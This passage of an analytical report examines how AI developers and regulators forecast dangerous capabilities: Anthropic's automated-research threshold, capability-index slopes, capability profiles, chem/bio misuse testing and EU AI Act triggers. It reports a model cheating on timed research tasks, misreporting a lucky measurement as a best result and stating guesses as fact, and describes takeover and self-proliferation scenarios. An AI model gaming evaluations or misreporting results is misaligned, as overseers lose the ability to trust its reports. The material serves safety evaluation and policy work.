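| A laboratory trial shows that models help novices complete the core tasks | No such result published |

A forecaster who predicted the general score perfectly could still be more than two years off if they chose the wrong row.

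Anthropic has since set separate thresholds for help with known and novel chemical and biological weapons. In June 2026 it treated the threshold for known weapons as reached, but judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached the one for novel weapons, even though it thought the model, without safeguards, could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources.

Evidence about novices has little bearing on the threshold for novel weapons, because the people most likely to create such weapons are already experts. Question-and-answer tests are also poorly suited to assessing this threshold, since their answer keys contain only what some expert already knows. SecureBio therefore had its own scientists work with a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that doesn't refuse requests. They concluded that it gave experts meaningful help, but that its judgement was too limited for it to work without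 them.

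## Automated AI research: an aggregate score used in a threshold decision

The decisions about cyber and biology rested on tests from those fields, and partly on precaution. For a third danger, the automation of AI research, Anthropic also consults an aggregate score. Automation could create a feedback loop in which AI models speed up the development of better models, which then speed it up further. Such a loop would make general capability rise faster, so a steeper slope in an aggregate score could be a sign of it.

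### What Anthropic's threshold requires

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for automated AI research that can be met in either of two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is that AI progress accelerates dramatically, for reasons probably related to automated research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, interprets dramatic acceleration as roughly two years of progress in one.

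Anthropic counts only acceleration that comes from AI toward the threshold, not acceleration that comes from hiring more people or buying more computing power. Anthropic also doesn't count a doubling in the amount of code each person writes as a doubling of progress, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns.

Anthropic therefore uses the slope mainly to rule acceleration out. If general capability is not rising faster than before, the company can be reasonably sure that AI is not speeding it up. If it is rising faster, someone has to find out why. But a constant slope is weaker evidence than this suggests, because AI could be offsetting a slowdown. Suppose research has become harder, so that people working without AI would have gained only 7 points a year instead of 14, and AI has doubled the pace back to 14. The slope would stay the same even though AI was responsible for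 half of the progress.

Anthropic tried the slope partly because the specific markers had become saturated. It used to give its models a group of research tasks and treat failure as evidence that a model could not speed up research much. Mythos Preview passed the company's thresholds on all but one task. On one task, it made a program run 399 times faster, where a 300-fold gain corresponds to about 40 hours of expert work. It also found new ways to cheat on two tasks, such as moving the computation outside the timed part of the program, and Anthropic excluded those attempts.

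### Two lines through the scores

Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the same kind of formula but adding internal benchmark results. The data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the public and internal data, so the scores aren't comparable with those on the public index.

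To look for acceleration, Anthropic uses only its own models that set a new company record, each at its best setting. It fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen breakpoint and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with each of the three model releases before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind the lowest and highest ratios, in points a year.

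| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The same scores therefore show either slightly less than a doubling or far more than a doubling, depending on a choice with no obvious right answer.

The steeper line depends on the scores of two models released two months apart, so a small error in either changes the slope a lot. If Mythos Preview's score was four points too high, the slope should be about 24 points a year lower, which would lower the ratio by 1.5. An error of that size is realistic, because the interval Anthropic later published for a similar model, Claude Mythos 5, extended about four points either side of the estimate.

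The error is so large because most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's collection were too easy for Mythos Preview. Anthropic checked the result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each past release, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend at first. The company concluded that the trend line had bent upwards, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. It considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty.

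### One jump or a faster pace

Even if scores were measured perfectly, the ratio couldn't immediately distinguish a single good model from a lasting change in the rate of progress. Figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, which a commenter quotes in the discussion of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, show why. A line through eight models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that rate.

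The table shows the slope that a line from the breakpoint to the newest model would have if those 5.8 points were a one-off gain and progress then continued at the old rate of 13.6 points a year.

| Time since the breakpoint | Apparent slope | Ratio to the old slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 48 | 3.6 |
| 4½ months | 29 | 2.1 |
| 1 year | 19 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 17 | 1.2 |

The ratio starts well above three and falls towards one, although the pace never changed after the jump. The slope in the second row is almost the same as the one Anthropic found with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, about four and a half months before Mythos Preview. One jump is therefore enough to explain that result. If the pace had really doubled, the ratio would stay near two as later models were added, but in April 2026 there were no later models to check.

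This also explains why estimates of the jump differ so much. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that the score rose by about eight points, a gain that would previously have taken about six months. The "eight months" in its title corresponds to the two months between the models multiplied by the highest ratio, 4.28. That ratio comes from a fitted line that rises more steeply than the two models' actual scores, so six months is the safer figure.

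### How often a bend is a false alarm

Ho and colleagues had already tested this kind of detection on simulated data, where they knew whether an acceleration had happened. In a typical simulation, ability rose at a constant rate, which then suddenly doubled. Each simulated model took a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The researchers calculated the index from those results, estimated the best breakpoint from the data and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes was high enough.

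The 38% false-alarm rate that Ho and colleagues found is an average of rates that ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on how noisy the scores were and how long a period they covered. Noise also had the largest effect on how quickly the method detected a real acceleration. Detection took about four times as long when the scores were eight times as noisy, and the size of the acceleration hardly affected it.

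An alarm with this error rate is only weak evidence of acceleration. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its pace has doubled, and the method would detect a real doubling nine times out of ten, an alarm raises that chance to 21% at the average false-alarm rate. No alarm lowers it to about 2%. This supports Anthropic's decision to use the slope to rule out acceleration, although the slope can't rule out the possibility that AI is masking a slowdown.

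Anthropic's own error rate could be higher or lower. Ho and colleagues' example had 600 simulated models over ten years, while Anthropic's trend line had eight models. But those eight had followed the line closely, which Anthropic argues should make a large departure easy to notice.

Ho and colleagues ran their method on actual models from 2023 onwards and found that the pace of improvement had risen from 0.352 to 0.689 of their units a year. That is a ratio of 1.95, just below the doubling they were looking for. The paper dates the change to April 2024 in its text and to March in a caption. When they included older models, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the date moved to mid-2024.

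That bend was slightly larger than the lower of Anthropic's figures for 2026, yet the best models of early 2024 could complete only tasks that take people minutes, so they are very unlikely to have doubled the pace of AI research. The estimated break also came several months before the first reasoning models, so reasoning training doesn't easily explain it. The cause is unclear, but a near-doubling of the slope can happen without automated research.

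### Anthropic's reasons for discounting the bend

Anthropic accepted that its line had bent upwards but gave four reasons why this did not mean that AI had doubled the pace of its research.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people responsible for the advances behind Mythos Preview, who confirmed that the AI models available at the time had not helped them much. The company didn't publish the details because the research was sensitive, but it told external reviewers more. If the account is accurate, it explains the gains Anthropic could identify. But outsiders can't check it, and interviews about particular breakthroughs may miss help spread thinly across a company, such as hundreds of experiments that each started a few hours earlier because of AI.

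Anthropic also pointed out that it was using a slope based on past progress to judge a threshold about future progress. The rise in scores up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any AI that contributed must have been an earlier model. Mythos Preview's own effect would appear only in its successors' scores.

This is correct but not very reassuring, because if an earlier model had caused the bend, the feedback loop would have started before anybody declared it. The slope is also a poor warning because it responds late. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the next model to raise the company's record, Mythos 5, came out in June. Adding the two or three months that detection took in Ho and colleagues' simulations gives a delay of about six months. If the pace had doubled in February, the company would have made what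 was previously a year's worth of progress by the time it found out.

The third argument is that researchers can work much faster without progress speeding up as much. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with using no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale, and writing code faster doesn't supply it. The company estimated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled, and that a doubling would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

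These figures allow a rough calculation. Assume that the pace of progress is proportional to productivity raised to some power e, the elasticity:

pace multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^e

If a 40-fold gain in productivity is needed to double the pace of progress, the elasticity e is about 0.19. A fourfold gain then speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or 1.3. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same gain would double the pace. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on an elasticity that nobody has measured well and on people's impressions of their own productivity. If people overestimate their productivity, Anthropic's argument becomes stronger.

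Finally, staff had made several early claims that Mythos Preview had produced a major research contribution by itself, but the contributions proved smaller than claimed when checked. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged a selection effect, because it followed up only positive claims and so could find exaggerated contributions but not ones that everyone had overlooked. A doubling could also come from many small efficiency gains without any impressive discovery.

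All four reasons come from sources other than the index, and the two that matter most, the interviews and the productivity estimate, depend on information from inside the company.

### What decided the matter

The slope had little influence on the final decision. Anthropic relied mainly on its experience using Mythos Preview in daily work, where the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this qualitative judgement, and Anthropic admitted that its basis was hard to show to outsiders because the model did so well on tasks with clear, checkable answers.

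A survey of 18 staff members was roughly consistent with the judgement. One thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. They reported that its main weaknesses were managing vague, week-long tasks, checking results, and research taste. In one example, the model was asked to make a program faster. At the end, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best.

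External testers found the same mixture when they gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem whose solution required five insights. The model rediscovered four of them, which might have taken an experienced engineer up to a week, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. But Mythos Preview judged its own ideas poorly and was overconfident about its conclusions. The testers noted that it had too little time, and that the problem was unusually easy to automate because success was easy to check.

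Anthropic used the aggregate score only as a reason to look more closely. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any previous model.

### The models that followed

If faster research had caused the jump, Anthropic's other new models should have benefited too. Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the old trend line, or less than a month ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a larger model. The commenter who quoted Anthropic's figures concluded that Mythos Preview had not sped up the company's research enough to change what Opus could do. That conclusion was premature, because Opus 4.7 came out too soon after Mythos Preview for Mythos Preview to have helped much in its development.

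The next release showed how much the scores depend on which tests are used. Anthropic had results from only 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 25 for previous launches. On those 11, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3. The April graph had put Mythos Preview at about 161. That drop of nearly three points equals more than two months of progress, or about half of Mythos Preview's original lead.

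In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 was about as far above the historical line as Mythos Preview had been. Based on the table of apparent slopes, we would expect this after a one-off jump, with new models following a line parallel to the old one. The company treated the result as evidence that progress was not accelerating further. Its unpublished internal measures and its experience with the model supported the same conclusion. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact 41 times, which was among the largest problems.

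The explanation based on size became less convincing when Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the trend. The improvement was no longer confined to the larger Mythos models. Methods developed for a large model may take a few months to reach smaller ones, or the underlying pace may have increased after all. Anthropic saw no further change of slope but called the evidence inconclusive.

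Opus 5 scored 162.1, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3, and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, with an interval from 157.3 to 165.4. The interval for Opus 5 is as wide as eight months of progress at the old pace, which is more than the jump that started the discussion. Despite their similar scores, the models performed differently on individual research tasks. Opus 5 sped up some already optimized training code 14-fold, compared with 8-fold for Mythos 5, but did worse at building a compiler.

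Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope ratio calculation, although its score was nominally the highest so far. The omission did not help the company's case, because including Opus 5 would probably have made the bend look smaller. Its gain of 0.8 points over Mythos 5 took about six weeks, a slower pace than the old trend.

By the autumn the evidence for a lasting change was stronger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes another advance in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. In November, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A single jump of 5.8 points spread over those thirteen months would give a ratio of about 1.4, so METR's estimate suggests that the April jump doesn't explain all of the acceleration. However, a fitted line can exaggerate a jump that falls in the middle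 of a period, and the lower end of METR's interval, 1.5, is close to what one jump could produce.

### What the bend meant to outsiders

Critics disagreed about whether the trend had bent. Ramez Naam's graph showed Mythos Preview near the existing trend. Outside estimates using the public index placed it only one or two months ahead, compared with five months on Anthropic's index.

Some of this difference comes from the choice of tests, but the two trends also cover different models. The public trend follows the best model from any developer, whereas Anthropic's follows only Anthropic models. When a company catches up with its rivals, its own trend will jump while the public one changes little or not at all, so Naam's graph and Anthropic's can both be right.

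Mowshowitz argued for comparing Claude models only with each other. That comparison suits this threshold better, because a feedback loop inside one company should show up first in that company's models. But it also picks up progress from copying a rival's methods or training a bigger model, neither of which requires automated research. The public line is less sensitive to a company catching up with its rivals, so it could also miss the early stages of a feedback loop in a company that was still behind.

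By November, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had been wrong not to declare the threshold crossed. METR's ratio of 1.9 can't settle that disagreement, because the policy's threshold depends on how much of the acceleration came from AI. The ratio would be very close to the threshold if Claude's own work caused the acceleration, but well short of it if a larger model did.

### How much of the research Claude leads

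Anthropic also has a more specific marker, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". In September 2026 it reported a share of 26%, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. The company used its own models to rate who was leading, so the figures could be too high or too low in ways outsiders can't easily check.

The share rose at least 26-fold in six months, during which Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. These findings are compatible because, even if Claude's 26% of the work took up none of the staff's time, the same people could do only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much. For their output to double, Claude would have to do half of the work. Even then, progress would not double if computing power remained scarce.

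The calculation leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead, which may be why staff reported a much larger productivity gain. Anthropic described that help as substantial on well-defined tasks and concentrated in engineering, with less effect on research judgement. If judgement is what limits progress, Claude could lead most of the work by volume while the pace barely changed.

But the share, unlike the slope, measures a likely cause of acceleration while that cause is growing, so a developer can see a change without waiting for the next generation of models. Turning the share into a date is harder, because the result depends on the curve chosen. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches 50% in about February 2027. An S-curve through the same two points, taking the February share as 1%, reaches it in October 2026.

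## Profiles of specific markers, and when to test for them

Many harms require several abilities at once, so a forecaster who follows only one marker may see it rise for years while the lack of another ability still holds attackers back. A capability profile records a separate score for each ability. Its value depends on how well the scores predict performance on untried tasks and how many tests a developer can keep up to date.

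### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a profile called ADeLe, which rates tasks and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes a person. Written guidelines describe what a task demands at each level, from 0 to "5 or more". GPT-4o used them to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with ratings five people agreed on.

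A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To isolate one ability, the researchers use only questions that place no higher demand on any other ability. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences.

In the paper's simplified example, a model has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0 of the same abilities. The model will probably fail because it is two levels short on the second ability. But its average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25, so a forecaster who compared the averages would expect it to succeed.

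Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models to estimate, from a question's demands, whether the model would answer correctly. They measured how often a predictor gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. The predictors averaged 0.84 on new questions from tasks they had trained on, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it scored 0.79 on new tasks, and its score fell much further on new benchmarks.

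A test of a dangerous ability is most like a new benchmark, so 0.75 is the most relevant figure. Reasoning models were the hardest to predict on new benchmarks, with prediction scores 0.05 to 0.11 lower than on familiar tasks. Zhou and colleagues think one cause is that their collection has too few very hard questions. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks. That number seems to be the prediction score of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions. The score for GPT-4o on new tasks was 0.85.

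A forecaster may not need 18 numbers. Zhou and colleagues report that six of the scales predicted about as well as the full set. They also compare ADeLe with average accuracy, which scores 0.5 because it assigns the same chance of success to every question. An index that also rates difficulty, as the ECI does for benchmarks, would be a stronger baseline.

The ADeLe Team's stronger argument against deriving abilities from the differences between models is that factor analysis can't find an ability nearly every model lacks, because the models hardly differ in it. Before onset, nearly every model lacks the dangerous ability. With ADeLe, people define the abilities in advance, so they can rate the demands of a dangerous task while every model still scores close to zero on it. Adding other models to the comparison can also change a model's ECI, but not its ADeLe abilities.

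These advance ratings are still rough. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts the difficulty of coding tasks for AI agents, and it treats predictions for a benchmark that no agent has attempted as a "coarse first estimate". ADeLe covers only text and includes few tasks for agents, and its team acknowledges that much stronger models have appeared since the first version. ADeLe predicts what an existing model can do, so a forecaster who wants a date still has to extrapolate each ability the task demands.

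### Keeping knowledge, refusals and harm apart

ADeLe's scales all use the same levels, but some aspects of a danger have no common unit. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured three stages of chemical and biological misuse: what a model knows, how well it resists pressure to help, and how usable its answers are when it does help. It tested 12 commercial models released over 41 months.

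Each model answered 3,773 multiple-choice questions, and a formula similar to the ECI's turned the results into a knowledge score. An automated attacker then held 298 conversations of up to five rounds with each model, making increasingly pressing requests, and GPT-4o-mini graded the model's resistance from 0 to 100. Finally, the researchers asked each model 200 open questions, counted how often it refused or returned nothing, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the severity of the remaining answers from 0 to 100.

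Adding these results would make no sense, because the knowledge score has an arbitrary zero, the grades are points on a scale, and the refusal rate is a percentage. Danger also rises with knowledge but falls with resistance. Jin and colleagues therefore compare the models on one measure at a time. For example, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored almost the same on knowledge, but 89.9 and 60.2 on resistance.

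The researchers multiply the share of questions a model answers by the average severity of its answers, which gives the average severity per question. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered every question, with an average severity of 69.6, so its product was also 69.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused 10.5% of the questions, and its answers to the rest had an average severity of 77.1, so its product was 69.0. The two products are nearly equal, but an attacker who can rephrase a refused question will get more severe answers from DeepSeek V4-Pro.

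Correlations between the three stages ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. With 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.57 to be statistically significant, so the data can't show whether the stages usually rise together.

The stages also need different kinds of forecast. Knowledge rose from older to newer models in every family, with few exceptions, so a forecaster can extend the trend. Resistance depends on each developer's decisions. It rose from 65 to 96 in OpenAI's models, while DeepSeek's models stayed below 75. Three Claude Opus models returned nothing in 68% to 79% of the rounds, probably because a filter outside the model blocked the replies. Anthropic could change such a filter quickly, and someone who stole the model would not face it.

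Jin and colleagues' grades are not suitable for setting a capability threshold. Three human experts regraded a sample of 50 answers and gave them an average severity of about 42, while GPT-4o-mini gave them about 60. If the threshold were 50, the average answer would exceed it only by GPT-4o-mini's grading. Jin and colleagues therefore use the grades only to rank models, and a ranking can't show whether even the most dangerous model is dangerous enough to need safeguards.

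A single entry in a profile can itself be a broad average. Only 304 of the knowledge questions concern specific hazards, and most of the others test ordinary science. On those 304, DeepSeek V4-Pro overtook GPT-5.5 as the leader, but its 1.3-percentage-point lead was within the margin of error.

### One benchmark for each dangerous ability

A profile can also cover many kinds of danger. The forum post *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* introduced a website from the campaign group PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory. The site took its list of nine dangerous abilities from the 2023 paper *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The table shows the benchmarks and best scores on TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page in April 2026.

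| Ability | Benchmark | Best score | Months without an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Situational Awareness Dataset | 85% | 4 |
| Self-proliferation | RepliBench | 68% | 13 |
| Chemical weapons | ChemBench | 66% | 13 |
| AI development | MLE-bench | 61% | 4 |
| Persuasion | MakeMeSay | 60% | 13 |
| Cyber attack | Cybench | 55% | 6 |
| Biological weapons | Virology Capabilities Test | 48% | 4 |
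| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% | 7 |
| Long-term planning | METR's time horizon | 12% | 4 |

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and whether somebody is testing it. Self-proliferation is a model's ability to copy itself elsewhere and obtain the money and computers to keep running. The page divides weapons into chemical and biological, and has no benchmark for deception, although deception was on the original list.

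The site extends each series of record scores with an S-curve, or with exponential growth if the measure has no maximum. Each projection starts from the latest record. Three of the records were 13 months old, and the general index rises by about 15 points in that time. An old record may mean that progress has stopped or that nobody has tested newer models, and the projection is the same in either case.

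TakeOverBench also lists the abilities that different disasters would require. In one scenario, AI systems in powerful positions work together to take control, which requires long-term planning (best score 12%), situational awareness (85%) and political strategy (23%). These percentages come from unrelated tests, so they don't show which ability is closest to being dangerous, and 23% on one test could be closer than 85% on another. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* says the site's founders have yet to work out the "red lines", the scores at which each ability becomes dangerous in a given scenario. Until they do, the site's projections of future scores can't be used to date the onset of dangerous capabilities.

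### The price of separate markers

A specialised test usually has results from far fewer models than a general index. If the results cover the same period and are equally noisy, the error in a trend shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so a trend based on eight models has twice the error of one based on 32. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for RE-Bench, based on eight models, had a 95% interval almost eight years wide.

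Markers are also informative for only a limited time. With the ECI formula, we can estimate how long the best models will score between 10% and 90% on a benchmark, the range in which it is informative. If the slope is 0.21, as for ARC-AGI, that range spans about 21 ECI points, which takes 18 months at the recent pace of progress. If the slope is about 0.5, as it seems to be for ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark stays informative for seven and a half months. A developer with ten markers that each last 18 months has to replace one about every two months, and has to link each new marker to the old one to keep a continuous trend.

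These tests cost more to build than to run. Twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest cyber range would cost about $5,000 in computing, but AISI spent five months building the range. In biology, a trial with novices can take most of a year.

*PACE* (2026) proposes predicting agents' results from a selection of cheaper questions that need no special software. For example, fixing bugs in real programs requires planning, writing code and checking it, all of which simpler benchmarks test. This could make frequent checks affordable, but the prediction will be too low if good tools make the full task easier for an agent.

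Results on full tasks depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. *Agent psychometrics* reports that an agent's ability is approximately the sum of a contribution from the model and one from the scaffold. Testers can therefore estimate how a new pairing of model and scaffold will perform if they have seen each in other pairings. On SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, such an estimate was as accurate as one based on about ten randomly chosen tasks. To improve elicitation, testers could use these estimates to look for the most promising scaffold before running a full test. A profile still requires good elicitation on every marker, because a model with the wrong tools for one test will seem to lack the ability that test measures.

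More markers also mean more false alarms. Suppose that each of ten markers has a 5% chance of raising an alarm about a harmless model, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

A developer that tests four harmless models a year would have at least one false alarm in 87% of years. If the markers share some sources of error, such as a fault in the testing software, false alarms will be less frequent but more likely to come several at a time.

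To bring the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%, the developer could cut each marker's rate to about 0.5%. If the noise follows a bell curve, this means raising the alarm level from 1.64 to 2.57 standard deviations above the typical result for a harmless model. A dangerous model whose true level on one marker is three standard deviations above that result would set off that marker's alarm 67% of the time instead of 91%.

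A solution that requires less testing is to run a second, more thorough test only after an alarm. If that test also has a 5% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent of the first test's, the chance that a harmless model fails both tests on at least one marker is about 2.5%. On average, the developer runs one thorough test for every two harmless models, rather than ten for each model. However, both tests have to detect a dangerous model, so if each catches 90% of dangerous models, together they catch 81%.

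### When will the last missing ability arrive?

A profile shows which abilities a model still lacks. For example, an attack might require a model to find a software flaw, exploit it and stay undetected, and a score of 60 points on a test of each ability might be enough.

| Ability | Needed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 60 | 62 | 85 |
| Exploiting flaws | 60 | 64 | 74 |
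| Staying undetected | 60 | 63 | 30 |
| Average | 60 | 63 | 63 |

Both models average 63, but only Model A can carry out the attack. To forecast when Model B's successors will be able to, we need to know how fast they are getting better at staying undetected. Further progress in finding and exploiting flaws won't change the date. If their score for staying undetected rises by two points a month, they will gain the remaining 30 points in 15 months. If the developer starts training for this ability and the rate rises to five points a month, they will gain them in six months.

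For any number of abilities, the wait is the longest of the individual waits:

wait = the largest value of (T_i − S_i) / g_i

Here T_i is the score the harm requires for ability i, S_i is the current score and g_i is the monthly gain. The value for an ability the model already has counts as zero.

This formula gives a date that is slightly too early when several forecasts are uncertain. If three abilities are each forecast to arrive in twelve months, with independent errors of typically three months, the last will arrive after about fourteen and a half months on average. The formula gives a date that is slightly too late when any one of several routes is enough to cause the same harm. If three routes are each forecast to open in twelve months, with the same errors, the first will open after about nine and a half months on average.

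If each marker detects a real ability 90% of the time and has a 5% false-alarm rate, requiring all three markers for an alarm almost eliminates false alarms from models with none of the abilities. But a model with two of them would cause a false alarm about 4% of the time. The alarm would also miss a model with all three 27% of the time, because one missed ability is enough to cancel it. A safety team might therefore start preparing when two of the markers are positive.

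The formula assumes that nothing can make up for a missing ability, but whether that is true depends on the attacker. An expert at hiding inside computer networks could make up for what Model B lacks and use it today. CSIS therefore recommends asking how a model's performance changes a credible route to harm. Forecasters need a separate list of missing abilities for each kind of attacker. Leaving out an ability the attacker needs will make the forecast date too early, and including one the attacker can do without may make it too late.

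### General measures as legal triggers

A regulator can't run a full profile on every model, so it needs a quick way to choose which models to examine. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", measured with suitable tools that include benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations).

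Developers of these models have to do extra testing. According to *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a draft of the EU's code of practice required them to always assess the risks of cyber attack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. So a general measure determines whether a developer has to produce something like a profile.

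The European Commission's Recital 111, which explains the purpose of these rules, says that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of capabilities and risks. Ruan and colleagues found that training compute is a weaker predictor than benchmark results. As training methods improve, equally dangerous models will also need less compute. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes identifying models with high-impact capabilities from their benchmark results. Like Ruan and colleagues' method, it uses principal component analysis to condense results from many benchmarks. If the Commission adopted this approach, an aggregate score could trigger legal obligations.

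But the study would measure models against a standard that rises as the best models improve. Vanschoren explains that the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. In two years, a model as capable as today's best might no longer qualify on this ground, although it would be just as able to help an attacker. A limit based on danger should change only if defences or attackers change. The compute limit at least stays the same until somebody amends it.

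The Commission can also designate a model individually if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the size or quality of the training data, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, and the model's reach. The Commission can therefore act on a specific marker even if a model is below the compute limit, but only once someone has noticed the model.

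Vanschoren recommends a "dual-trigger" system that considers both general capabilities and tests for particular harms. To save money, developers would run the expensive tests only on models that pass a general capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. He also warns that a model below the frontier can still be dangerous. Such a model would not get the expensive tests unless its developer had declared a high-risk use, so the cheaper tests for particular harms have to cover models below the threshold too.

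### Comparison with a model already judged safe

The EU's code of practice also uses general similarity to decide when a developer can skip some requirements. Developers normally have to let independent outsiders test their models, but the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes an exemption for a model that is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code. The developer has to show that the two models have comparable benchmark results and are similar in other respects, such as architecture. Usually only the developer of both models has enough information to do this. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that such models are also exempt from a duty to publish summaries of their safety reports. METR's sample safety framework for companies has a section for comparing models in this way.

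The exemption makes sense for a minor update, because repeating every test would take experts away from models that are more likely to be dangerous. How much risk it adds depends on which benchmark results are compared. Suppose a company gives a model extra training in hacking. The architecture stays the same and results in mathematics, science and languages hardly change, so the average scores before and after the training would be similar. Comparing the cyber results separately would reveal the difference, provided the old cyber tests have not saturated.

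Developers use general measures less formally in their own decisions. Anthropic used its index as a reason to look more closely at Claude Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI's frameworks start from specific tests.

### How a trigger misses a specialised model

The general score that should trigger testing depends on how far a model's ability in the dangerous domain can exceed what its general score predicts. Suppose a typical model meets the cyber threshold at a general score of 160, and models' cyber abilities vary around the predicted level with a standard deviation of five points. The table shows what happens if testing starts at different scores.

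| Trigger | Models at this score that already meet the cyber threshold | Head start for testing |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 50% | none |
| 155 | 16% | 4 months |
| 150 | 2% | 9 months |

At 14 points a year, lowering the trigger from 160 to 150 means running the full tests on every leading model for about nine months longer. The extra testing may be worthwhile to catch nearly all ordinary models. But the lower trigger won't catch a model built for hacking that is 20 points better at it than expected from its general score. Such a model would meet the cyber threshold at a general score of 140, and its developer might never build a version that reaches 150.

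The compute limit has the same weakness. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.9 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the limit. A company could train a model of this size mainly on code and records of successful attacks without triggering the presumption. It could also attach better hacking tools to an existing model, which requires no training.

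Tying tests to a developer's actions would cover some of these cases. For example, a developer could run the full cyber tests whenever it trains a model specifically for security work or gives a model new attack tools, whatever the model's general score. Cheap cyber tests on every release would also catch some specialised models whose developers don't declare their purpose. Neither measure helps if someone downloads an open-weight model and trains it further in private, so the original developer has to try that kind of training itself before releasing the model.
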